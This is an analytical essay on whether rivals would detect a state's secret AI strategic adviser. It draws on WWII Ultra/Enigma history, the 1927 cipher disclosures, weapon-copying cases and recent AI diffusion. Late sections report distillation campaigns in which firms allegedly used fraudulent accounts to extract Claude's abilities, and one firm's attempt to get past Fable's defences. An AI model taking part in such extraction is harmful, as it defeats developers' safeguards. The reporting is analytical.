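The 15-point improvement in these examples is an assumption. Weisiger's 2025 essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it is easy to overstate the military advantages of even very advanced AI. Competent enemies avoid being predictable in war, so even a perfect planner would lose a significant share of the time. An AI planner might also have blind spots that enemies could find and exploit.

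Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they took an enormous risk. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have identified this plan as the best option available, but it would still have been a gamble. Similarly, an AI might find the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but the losses would still be heavy.

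Even military victory often fails to produce the political result a state wants. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power. He thinks AI could have its clearest advantage in cyberwarfare, but doubts that even there it could leave an enemy defenceless. He concludes that leaders who accept these limits will have little reason for secrecy or for starting a war to stop a rival's AI.

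If Weisiger is right, an AI adviser would rarely produce successes spectacular enough to make a rival suspicious. The state using it would also have less to gain from each use. A rival might still overreact, because its response depends on how powerful it thinks the adviser is. Weisiger expects military AI to be politically destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

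The best reply to Weisiger is that an adviser can matter without producing decisive victories. A state that wins 65 of 100 minor disputes instead of 50 has gained fifteen, perhaps without any win that historians would call decisive. Most of his examples involve attacking prepared enemies, but much of what governments do is negotiate, build coalitions and avoid mistakes. Scharre reports that one professional StarCraft II player realised, after losing to AlphaStar, how much his play relied on forcing mistakes. A government that made fewer careless errors would similarly deprive its rivals of opportunities they had come to expect.

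Scharre also argues that AI systems fight differently from people, as well as better. In a simulated dogfight, an AI pilot beat an experienced human 15–0, partly by shooting head-on at close range, which pilots are not allowed to do in training because of the risk of collision. An AI adviser might therefore recommend conspicuous moves even if its overall advantage was small. But Scharre also says that AI systems often cope badly with small changes in the rules, and that military leaders may be reluctant to trust a plan they do not understand. Reluctant leaders would reject some of the AI's best ideas, along with many of those most likely to reveal that they were using it.

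A smaller advantage can also bring a larger total gain before a rival becomes convinced. With a success rate of 65%, the state gains about ten extra successes in the 66 decisions it takes a rival to go from even odds to 20 to 1. With a rate of 56%, it gains about 25, because the rival needs 415 decisions. But at ten decisions a year, those 25 successes would take more than forty years, far longer than any lead in AI is likely to last. Over a two-year lead, a state with a 65% success rate would gain about three extra successes, and a rival that started at odds of 1 to 100 would typically have reached only about 1 to 40.

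## What wartime opponents inferred from the use of decrypted messages

Between 1941 and 1944, the German navy investigated at least three times whether the Allies were reading its Enigma messages, and each time concluded they were not. It had more evidence than a rival that sees ten government decisions a year. Convoys steered around its U-boats, and Allied forces turned up at remote places where U-boats had arranged to meet. German codebreakers could even read some of the Allies' own estimates of where the U-boats were. The navy reached the wrong conclusion partly because of Allied precautions and partly because of what it already believed.

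### How the Allies disguised Ultra

The Allies limited how many people knew about Ultra. An Anglo-American agreement of June 1943, released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1943), provided for the intelligence to reach field commanders through special channels and under special security rules. The British used special liaison units, small teams at commanders' headquarters that did not take orders from those commanders. The team deciphered each message from Bletchley Park, showed it to the few officers on an approved list, then took it back and destroyed it. Those officers could not repeat its wording in their orders, and they had to stay away from places where the enemy might capture them. If the Germans seized a British division's papers, they might therefore find an order to attack but not the reason for it.

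Early in the war, Bletchley Park also rewrote decrypts to look like reports from Boniface, a fictional spy who supposedly ran a network of agents inside Germany. Because of this disguise, some British officers who distrusted spies gave the reports too little weight.

Before attacking a target they had found through decrypts, the Allies often sent an aircraft to look for it, so that the enemy would have a visible explanation for the attack. They did this in their campaign against Italian supply convoys in November 1941. British and Commonwealth troops had just begun an offensive in the Libyan desert, and London had learned from decrypts that Rommel, the German commander there, was desperately short of fuel. According to the Naval Wargames Society, a hobby group, Churchill insisted on cutting the supply line completely. Admiral Cunningham, who commanded the Mediterranean Fleet, agreed to add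 a second group of warships to Force K, which was already hunting convoys from Malta.

Decrypts showed that the Italians were running three convoys at once. A cruiser squadron protected the largest, while the other two had two ships each and only light cover. Shortly before midnight on 21 November, reconnaissance aircraft found the large convoy and one of the small ones east of Malta. That night a submarine and torpedo aircraft damaged two of the cruisers, and the large convoy turned back. On 24 November, Force K sank two German ships carrying fuel to Benghazi.

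The reconnaissance flights disguised the use of decrypts, but they also helped find the convoys. A decrypt might give a convoy's ports and timetable, but ships ran late or changed course, so aircraft still had to locate them. The flights explained each attack, but an Italian officer who compared many convoys could have asked why the aircraft so often searched the right area. German officers in the Mediterranean did wonder why the convoys lost so many ships, but they tended to blame traitors in the Italian navy.

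The British also tried to limit how often they acted on decrypts. In the summer of 1941, decrypts helped the Royal Navy catch seven tankers and supply ships that had supported the battleship Bismarck, according to a naval history released by the U.S. Department of Defense. The Admiralty had planned to spare two ships, the Gedania and the Gonzenheim, so that the sweep would look less complete. British warships happened to meet both anyway, and the German navy later investigated whether a leak had led to the Gedania's capture.

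The best-known story about rationing the use of decrypts, that Churchill knew about the raid on Coventry and sacrificed the city to protect Ultra, is false, though many people believe it. More than 500 German bombers attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, killing hundreds of people and destroying the medieval cathedral (Thomas, 2025). *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) traces the myth to three books, by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

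The decrypts did not identify the target, according to the International Churchill Society's *Did Churchill let Coventry burn* (2013), and most intelligence pointed to London, the Thames Valley or the coasts of Kent and Essex. By the Society's account, Churchill was driving to the country that afternoon when he opened a dispatch predicting a raid on London, and he turned back to wait for it there. By the time he learned the real target, it was too late for fighters to do much. The Society is not a neutral source on Churchill, but Howard and Kahn, the historians Axelrod cited, also disputed the claim that he knowingly let Coventry be bombed, so the raid is not evidence that a government would sacrifice a city to protect a source.

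After each attack that relied directly on decrypts, American analysts searched German messages for signs of suspicion, according to the U.S. Navy's *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*. The decrypts therefore helped the Allies judge whether Ultra was still safe. A state with an AI adviser would usually lack this advantage.

### The German inquiry of October 1941

In May 1941, the British seized an Enigma machine from a German submarine, U-110, and cipher documents from weather ships. By September they were reading U-boat messages 41 hours after transmission, and by October the delay had fallen to 26 hours, according to a Naval Submarine League digest of research by the historian Timothy Mulligan.

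Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were slipping past his patrol lines and asked the Naval War Staff whether the enemy had broken the cipher. The staff replied on 19 September that this was out of the question, but opened an investigation. Nine days later, Dönitz learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had compromised the ciphers or someone was committing treason.

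The investigators chose four suspicious events and looked for the enemy's most likely source of information in each. One possible source was direction-finding, which locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places.

| Suspicious event | The investigators' explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September gave the positions of U-boats on their way to the southern Atlantic | The boats had used their radios west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way |
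| A British submarine appeared at the refuelling point | It was probably checking places where U-boats might resupply |
| The British captured the Gedania and the submarine U-570 | Both crews had had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British shipping order of 17 September seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols | Sightings, air reconnaissance, direction-finding and good staff work could explain it, though betrayal was possible |

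Each explanation was plausible, but the investigators considered each event separately. If the four events were independent and each was only twice as probable with a broken cipher as without one, all four together were sixteen times as probable with a broken cipher.

The investigators made a different mistake about the refuelling point. They noticed that U-111 had named the place in a radio message, but they thought an enemy who had read the message would have set a proper trap for the three U-boats heading south, not sent a single submarine. A state that uses its intelligence advantage poorly can therefore appear not to have one.

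Dönitz soon received more reassurance. On 21 December he told the staff that a "special source" had confirmed that U-570's crew had destroyed its cipher material before the British captured the boat. The source may have been coded letters from prisoners of war, but Mulligan's work leaves open the possibility that British intelligence let the information through or even supplied it.

The inquiry still hurt the Allies. The investigators complained that far too many offices had access to Triton, the new U-boat cipher, and the navy restricted it to eight commands and six flotillas. With its fourth rotor, Triton was unreadable to the Allies for most of 1942.

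### Radar, receivers and rumours of treason

After the Allies broke Triton in December 1942, Dönitz became suspicious again. In January 1943 his U-boats searched the North Atlantic convoy routes for two and a half weeks and found nothing, according to an unattributed history on the website Weapons and Warfare. He asked Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, the naval intelligence chief who had investigated in 1941, to investigate again.

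Maertens again concluded that Enigma was secure. The Allied reports that his codebreakers had read attributed the U-boat positions to direction-finding, and papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port. Maertens also argued that the British had only a vague idea of where two groups of U-boats were, whereas decrypts would have told them exactly. This argument repeated the mistake about the refuelling point. Chris Intel Corner (2014), a research blog, notes that Bletchley Park's success with naval messages was intermittent, and often late, until September 1943.

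Two of Dönitz's officers, Hessler and Schnee, investigated more systematically. They listed everything the Allies could have learned from radio bearings, sightings, radar and attacks on ships, then compared the list with Allied reports that the Germans had intercepted. According to another unattributed account on Weapons and Warfare, these sources could explain all but one or two cases. The test was sensible, but it could show only that the Allies might have managed without decrypts.

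On 2 February, the Germans found a new kind of radar in a British bomber that had come down at Rotterdam. The radar used a wavelength that the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect, so an aircraft could surprise a U-boat on the surface. Dönitz concluded that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the Allies were getting their information mainly from airborne radar.

Some reports fitted this explanation badly. On 18 April, the Allies suspected 20 U-boats in an area that contained 18. On 27 April, they placed five near a resupply point where no U-boat had used its radio for several days, which Dönitz found disquieting. On 7 May, they estimated that 10 to 15 U-boats were patrolling an area that contained 12, according to the U-boat command's war diary, which the U-boat Archive reproduces.

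A German analyst who blamed aircraft for a typical U-boat loss would often have been right. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes airborne radar as the U-boats' chief enemy in direct combat for most of the war. In the summer of 1943, the Allies sank nine of the twelve submarines that were refuelling other U-boats at sea. Many historians have credited Enigma decrypts, but Clay Blair, quoted in Chris Intel Corner (2012), found from a declassified American study that they contributed to only two of the nine sinkings.

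Convoy results alone would have misled the analyst even more, by suggesting that the Allies knew less in 1943 than in 1942. In August and September 1942, when the Allies could not read U-boat messages, two-thirds of convoys escaped detection. In the first five months of 1943, when the Allies often could read them, fewer than half did. Other changes, including in the number of U-boats on patrol, outweighed the effect of the decrypts.

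Later in 1943, the German navy blamed its Metox receivers, which were supposed to warn U-boats of radar but gave off radiation themselves. The Naval Staff wrote in its war diary that this radiation had "in all probability" played a fatal part in the collapse of submarine warfare since May.

The German navy had received a direct warning that August. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of a book by R. A. Ratcliff, attributes it to an agent inside the US Navy, who reported that the Americans were reading Enigma messages. Little action followed. The Naval War Staff's diary entry for 10 August, which the U.S. Navy quotes, is less explicit. It mentions an agent in the United States and says the Americans could "pick up" submarine radio traffic, which might mean only that they could intercept it. The staff thought the report very improbable but ordered another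 careful check.

Rumours that the codes had been broken also circulated among the U-boat crews. In September 1943, a captured captain hid a warning in a letter, saying that the enemy had learned of a meeting point by reading a message. The navy's leaders treated the constant talk of broken codes as Allied propaganda meant to damage morale, even though it was correct.

### A crisis in the Indian Ocean

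The Germans became most alarmed after losses in a part of the ocean where they did not expect Allied patrols. In February 1944, the Allies sank the supply ship Charlotte Schliemann in the Indian Ocean, and a month later the Brake. The captain of a U-boat refuelling from the Brake reported that the enemy had presumably been compromising these refuelling meetings systematically. By that evening, the German navy also had reason to think it had lost a submarine at a meeting point 480 miles south of Cape Town.

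The navy began issuing emergency cipher arrangements within 48 hours. In one procedure, the key depended on the names of a U-boat's own crew members, so only the captains who needed a message could read it. This could have stopped a traitor or thief who had the usual keys, but it did not hinder the Allied codebreakers. An exhaustive investigation apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships through direction-finding and analysis of radio traffic alone.

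American analysts had tried to work out what the Germans would see. U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of the 48 major U-boat meetings from September 1943 to March 1944. The Allies' absence from the other 27 made the pattern hard to interpret, especially as the Germans thought that Allied patrols were almost everywhere. The analysts thought German fears might have stayed dormant if two important ships had not been lost so close together in such a remote area.

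At the end of March, an American commander sent out an estimate of U-843's position based on decrypts, and the Germans read his message. U-843's captain confirmed that the estimate was very accurate and said he knew of no sighting that could explain it. But he had used his radio six days earlier, so the German navy could again attribute the estimate to direction-finding.

Later in 1944, the German navy began giving individual U-boats their own ciphers. The U.S. Navy believed the March losses had prompted the change. Breaking one of these ciphers took as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic, and the Allies solved very few before Germany surrendered. The German navy had greatly improved its security while still believing that nobody could break Enigma by analysis.

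### Why the navy trusted Enigma, and how the Allies caught a similar leak

The manufacturer had promoted Enigma by citing the number of possible substitutions for each letter typed, which Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, reports as more than 15 million million. Nobody could have tried them all, so the British narrowed the search by guessing phrases that a message was likely to contain, using captured documents and building machines that quickly ruled out most settings.

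German intelligence was also badly organised to discover that its ciphers had been broken. According to Publishers Weekly's short review of *Delusions of Intelligence*, Ratcliff argues that intelligence had a low priority in Germany, which led agencies to compete and keep their work separate. The navy's communications service was also responsible for judging whether its own ciphers were safe. Times Higher Education reports that the men who had made Germany's wartime codes did not accept that the Allies had broken Enigma until the British government announced it in 1974.

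The British were slow to doubt their own ciphers too. German codebreakers were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Allies used to direct convoys in the North Atlantic. The U.S. Navy became more suspicious in February 1943, when U-boat patrol lines shifted just before an attack on a convoy, but it had no proof yet.

Decrypted German messages gave the Allies proof that Germany was reading their convoy messages. The British had learned of the leak from Enigma decrypts in December 1942, according to Weapons and Warfare. In March 1943, an American analyst named McMahan saw that Dönitz had cancelled an order after a few hours and sent his U-boats in a very different direction. McMahan asked to see the Allies' convoy messages and found one ordering the detour that Dönitz had reacted to. The Allies replaced the cipher in June.

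Convoy losses had many possible causes, as did the results that German investigators studied. McMahan instead matched one message with a reaction to it a few hours later. A rival investigating an AI adviser would learn far more from a stolen recommendation and the order that followed it than from years of good results.

### Killing Admiral Yamamoto

Acting on a decrypted message may not reveal that it was read, even when the act is very specific. In April 1943, American codebreakers decrypted a message containing the flight schedule of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. The message gave precise times for his visit to bases near Bougainville Island and the number of aircraft in his party (Cox, 2018, *Operation Vengeance*).

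Admiral Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, discussed whether to kill Admiral Yamamoto with his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. Layton thought that Japan had no other admiral of Yamamoto's stature and that his death would badly damage the Japanese navy's morale. A state following a threshold rule would save its source for an occasion like this, because the gain was large and the opportunity was unlikely to come again.

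The attack was conspicuous. The only available fighters that could make the trip needed extra fuel tanks, and they flew a roundabout route of about 600 miles to avoid detection. They met Yamamoto's two bombers on 18 April and shot both down. The fighter pilots had heard a cover story that Australian coast watchers near Rabaul had supplied the information, but they soon guessed that it came from intercepted messages.

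Secrecy then broke down almost immediately. HistoryNet recounts that before landing, one pilot announced over an open radio channel that the target would never dictate peace terms in the White House. The Japanese monitored American aviation frequencies. The US Navy was so angry about the pilots' loose talk that it withdrew its nomination of the mission's leader for the Medal of Honor and gave him a lesser award.

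Historians know much less about Japan's reasoning than about Germany's. American codebreakers went on reading Japanese naval messages, so whatever the navy concluded evidently did not lead it to shut them out. The navy could also blame the army's communications. The staff officer who arranged the transmission of Yamamoto's schedule already feared that the enemy had compromised them, and was mortified to learn that the message had gone through army channels despite his orders. Japan apparently found a sunken vessel a clearer reason to act than an improbable ambush. Three months earlier, it had made changes after losing a submarine in shallow water, where American divers recovered material that helped the codebreakers.

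After the war, the Americans had little reason to keep the secret. By 10 September 1945, the N.Z. Press Association's *Yamamoto's End* had reported that codebreaking led to Yamamoto's death.

### Two disclosures in 1927

Governments reacted much faster when they saw that someone else had their messages. On 12 May 1927, British police raided the London headquarters of the Soviet trade delegation and of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, to look for secret documents allegedly stolen from the War Office (University of Warwick, *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*).

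Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin then justified the government's actions to the House of Commons by reading from deciphered Soviet telegrams. He admitted that the police had not found them in the raid, so Moscow could tell that Britain had been reading its messages. The Soviet Union moved its diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, which use each random key for only one message and are practically unbreakable if used correctly.

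Britain gained little in return. The Spectator's *News of the Week* said at the time that nobody had ever doubted that the raid meant a break with Moscow. Baldwin used up a valuable source mainly to defend a decision that people already expected. Britain had published Soviet decrypts in 1920 and 1923 and then broken the replacement ciphers, which may have made another disclosure seem less risky than it was.

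Germany received a similar shock in 1927. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an American lawyer in London had gained access in 1925 to a file of more than 10,000 decrypts from Room 40, Britain's codebreaking office in the First World War. He took several hundred out of the country and gave them to the German government in 1927 as part of a lawsuit. Within weeks, the German army and foreign ministry began urgent programmes to improve their ciphers. One result was an Enigma machine with a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters and made the cipher much harder to break. This was a correct response to codebreaking, but the machine later helped convince the Germans that codebreaking was no longer possible.

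In both cases, the opponent did not need to estimate how probable the holder's successes were. For an AI adviser, the closest equivalent to Baldwin's telegrams would be a leaked transcript of its advice.

### Starting from a different belief

These cases suggest only that rivals explained away strong evidence of codebreaking when they thought it was impossible and had other explanations at hand. The Germans became most alarmed in the Indian Ocean, where the usual explanation of widespread Allied patrols was weak, but they still trusted their cipher and suspected theft and treason instead.

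Governments know that AI systems can give strategic advice, and many have their own. A rival may doubt that a state's AI adviser is better than its human ones, but it cannot dismiss the idea the way the German navy dismissed the possibility that its codes had been broken. It would therefore need less evidence to be convinced.

The rival would still have other explanations, and some would be true, as radar was for many U-boat losses. Successes with other causes would help hide the adviser's contribution. But a rival that expects AI everywhere could also wrongly credit AI with what a spy had done.

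The rival's own institutions could make it less likely to suspect that another state has better AI. An agency that has assured its leaders that their national AI is the world's best would not want to report that it isn't. Maertens was in a similar position when he investigated ciphers that his own organisation had called safe. A rival that wanted an honest answer would have to ask people who had not built or bought its system.

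The wartime record also overrepresents secrets that survived. Ultra is famous because the Allies used it for years and could eventually compare their own records with Germany's. A source that an enemy shut off after one success left a much shorter record, and the codebreakers who lost it may never have learned whether the enemy had discovered them or had changed its keys routinely. Ultra's survival therefore does not show how often a secret survives use. The 1927 cases do not show this either, because Britain and the lawyer revealed the decrypts themselves, not just successes that depended on them. A fair estimate would require a list of the broken ciphers that governments acted on, including those they lost access to within weeks, with the reason for each loss, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

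## Whether seeing a capability makes rivals copy it faster

A rival that concludes a state has a superior AI adviser may try to build its own. Governments in the Second World War feared the same response to new weapons, and sometimes kept a working device out of battle for a year or more so that the enemy could not copy it. The Allies eventually used three devices they had feared would be copied, so we can check what the enemy already knew and how fast it responded.

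### Foil, fuzes and radar

Window was the British name for strips of metal foil, cut to suit the radar's wavelength, that bombers dropped in clouds to hide themselves among the echoes. The British had Window ready in 1942 but held it back because they feared that Germany would copy it and use it to bomb Britain.

Germany already had the same device, so each side was protecting a secret that the other knew. German engineers had tested foil strips at Düppel, near Berlin, and Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, stopped the work for fear that the British would learn of it.

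The Royal Air Force finally dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and lost only 12 of 791 bombers. German bombers dropped their own foil over England less than eleven weeks later. They could respond quickly because Germany had already developed the technique and only had to reverse an order against using it. The retaliation did limited harm because Germany had few bombers left to send.

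Germany also changed its defences. Day fighters flew at night without radar guidance and attacked bombers lit up by searchlights, a tactic known as Wild Boar. German pilots had first tried this a few weeks before Hamburg, so Window sped up the adoption of an idea they already had. Engineers added equipment to help radars distinguish fast-moving aircraft from slowly falling foil.

The proximity fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell that set off the shell when it came close to a target. Gunners no longer needed a direct hit, and shells became perhaps five to ten times as lethal as those that exploded on contact. The US Navy first shot down an aircraft with the fuze in January 1943, but the Allies long refused to fire it over land where the enemy might recover a dud. They allowed its use against V-1 flying bombs over England in the summer of 1944 because duds would fall on British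 soil or into the sea. American field artillery in Europe began using it only that December.

German engineers started work on proximity fuzes in the 1930s, stopped in 1940 and resumed in 1944. They made several hundred working prototypes before the war ended. Hungary, Germany's ally, developed a rocket fuze that would react to the sound of an aircraft. The timing of the German revival does not show that Allied proximity-fuzed shells prompted it, since Allied bombing already gave Germany a strong reason to want better anti-aircraft fire. The hard part was mass-producing tiny radio valves that could survive being fired from a gun, and nobody could learn how to do that by seeing the shells bring down aircraft.

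The Soviet Union got the fuze from a spy, without having to find a dud. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who spied for Moscow, gave his Soviet contact a complete fuze in December 1944, the same month that American artillery began firing it in Europe. The Allies had avoided using the fuze on land for almost two years to keep it from Germany, but this did not protect it from espionage at home.

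H2S, the radar the Germans found in a crashed bomber near Rotterdam, showed aircrews a rough map of the ground below. It depended on the cavity magnetron, a copper valve that generated very short radio waves at high power. The British had argued over whether to fly H2S over Germany, because the magnetron's copper block would probably survive a crash. They first used it on a raid at the end of January 1943 and lost a set to the Germans within days.

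In the 1930s, the German engineer Hans Hollmann had patented a magnetron similar to the British one, but German researchers had largely given up on such short wavelengths. The captured set showed them that the British had made these wavelengths work. By September 1943, about seven months after the capture, Germany had introduced a receiver called Naxos that let night fighters home in on bombers that were using H2S. But the first German night-fighter radar with a cavity magnetron entered service only in April 1945, about 26 months after the capture, and only about 25 sets saw action.

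If an AI adviser followed the same pattern, a rival would find ways to counter its advice well before the rival had an equally good adviser. The rival would also have less evidence to study than the Germans did. They could take H2S apart and examine the strips of foil that Window left all over Hamburg, but an AI adviser leaves no equipment or debris to examine.

### The atomic bomb

The bombing of Hiroshima clearly revealed a new weapon, and no rival could attribute the destruction to luck or gifted commanders. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years later, on 29 August 1949, but it had already begun work on one before Hiroshima.

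By the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in Britain had obtained the findings of a secret study that judged a uranium bomb feasible. Stalin authorised a Soviet project in 1942. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, before the United States had used it. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

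Hiroshima raised the priority of the Soviet atomic bomb project more than it added to what Soviet physicists knew. They had already believed that a bomb was possible, but the bombing convinced the leaders who controlled the money. Two weeks after it, Stalin put the project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, with power to take labour and materials from across the Soviet economy.

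The effect of the Hiroshima bombing on the date of the Soviet bomb is hard to separate from two other events of 1945. On 12 August, six days after the bombing, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history that described which methods of producing bomb material the Americans had pursued, so other countries did not have to explore every method themselves. The Soviet Union also seized a large amount of uranium in and around Germany, which by its own account saved it at least a year. It would have had the uranium, and Fuchs's description of the bomb, even if the Americans had never dropped one.

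An AI adviser's successes are unlikely to demonstrate its ability as clearly as Hiroshima demonstrated the atomic bomb, because they would have other plausible explanations. If a rival's AI experts already wanted more money for strategic AI, a series of ambiguous defeats would help their case much less than one undeniable demonstration.

Secrecy can reveal a programme. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his earlier discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and that spring he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

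Flyorov's reasoning was sound. If the journals would normally have carried five papers on fission over the period he checked, and papers appeared independently, the chance of finding none would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Luck was therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the physicists could have moved to other war work, as many had. The Americans had created this clue themselves by agreeing to withhold their papers so that Germany could not use them. It is unclear how much the letter influenced Stalin, whose intelligence service already had the reports from Britain.

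A government could make the same mistake with AI. If a group of researchers known for work on machine strategy all stopped publishing in the same month, a rival might reasonably suspect that the government had hired them. The signal would be weaker than it was in 1942, because AI companies now keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, and the rival would have to rule out that explanation.

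### From AlphaGo to Mythos

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is the usual example of an AI demonstration that prompted a rival to act. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the AlphaGo matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

The order of events fits this account, but China had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional. AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie in China only two months before the 2017 plan, too late to have prompted work on it. The earlier match may well have raised the plan's ambition and helped its supporters, but China would probably have had some kind of AI plan without it.

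The spread of large language models offers better evidence, because researchers have studied it case by case. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped this up more than any other factor, including sponsored computing power and open-source training tools. DeepMind and Google had the resources to build such a model earlier, but they seem not to have realized how useful it would be or how predictably language models would improve as they got larger.

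Rethink Priorities found that access to computing power was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. Seeing GPT-3 therefore made the most difference to organisations that could already afford to build a similar model. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a companion piece, developers who obtained such a model before May 2022 had mostly built it by extending their own related work (incremental research) rather than by copying GPT-3 exactly. Replication and open publication became the main route only after Meta released its replica, OPT-175B.

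The same distinction would apply to states. A rival with large datacentres but no interest in using AI for strategy could learn a great deal from discovering that another government's AI adviser worked, while the discovery would be of little use to a rival that already believed such advisers work but was short of chips.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have changed DeepSeek's direction. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven, for its 2026 article *The Imitation Trap*, that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. The people behind DeepSeek were looking for an ambitious project at the time and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. This is one anonymous recollection, but like the GPT-3 study, it describes capable people learning from a rival's product where to put their effort.

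Two years later, DeepSeek surprised the Americans with R1, a model released on 20 January 2025 that performed close to the best American models at a reportedly much lower cost. The following day the White House announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on datacentres. Stargate was too large to have been planned overnight in response to R1, although it might have looked like a response to someone who knew only the month of each event.

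R1 did affect how Americans think about Chinese AI. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many of them are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Some wonder whether China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. One striking success can evidently keep a rival worried long after evaluations should have reassured it, so suspicion of a state's AI adviser may also be slow to fade.

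Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the clearest recent case of a capability that rivals knew about but could not use. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and gave access only to a group of large companies and other organisations for defensive work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reported that few Chinese observers loudly doubted the claims. By August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described a government that praised open AI in public but privately feared a closed American model.

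Chinese developers treated Mythos as a target. In June a co-founder of Z.ai said that China would have a comparable model by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The same month, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in AI that improves itself, after Anthropic said Mythos was getting closer to this. But Chinese companies were racing to match American models long before April, so a public target may have changed what they worked on without making them work faster.

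The time followers take to catch up does not suggest that seeing a capability greatly speeds up copying. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. If each impressive release had greatly sped up the followers relative to the leaders, the gap should have narrowed. This is weak evidence, because the leaders were also speeding up and might have pulled further ahead if the followers had not seen their releases.

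### Did exposure change the effort to copy Claude?

Developers' reports on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, give a closer view of how imitators react. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each campaign targeted the abilities Anthropic considers most distinctive of Claude, including coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

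A new release therefore changed the direction of the copying almost immediately, but the copying was already under way. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), American security agencies stated in September that six Chinese companies had been systematically mining American models since 2024.

The later figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The count for DeepSeek rose from 150,000 in the February report to 12.1 million in fourteen days of July.

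These numbers don't show that more impressive models provoked more copying. Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying, and the two reports cover periods of different lengths. Some of the later traffic also came from customers of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which allegedly forwarded the requests to Claude. The claims come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

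Infobae reports that Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences harder to get past and turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. Knowing exactly which capability it wanted did not help Zhipu get past Fable's defences.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites two explanations from the press, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House and that he thought distillation could help ByteDance catch up with Claude but would make it hard to overtake. A rival that learns of a state's superior AI adviser might similarly look for a different approach, in which case that state's secret methods would be of little use to it.

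A government's private adviser would be much harder to distil than Claude, because an imitator cannot open thousands of accounts with a system inside a defence ministry. But the imitator could distil the public model that the ministry had built its system on, even without noticing anything unusual about the government's decisions.

### Learning of an adviser from published sources

Rivals can now find out what another country's AI can do without watching that country's decisions. American developers publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, and independent organisations test the models on public benchmarks. These sources show how good the underlying AI is at tasks such as programming and reasoning, but not whether a government takes its advice.

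Governments themselves disclose that their officials use AI. In March 2025, the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning, starting with American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. That July it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often consulted AI tools for a second opinion. Without analysing any treaties, a rival that read these reports would know that officials consult AI and roughly how capable the publicly known models are.

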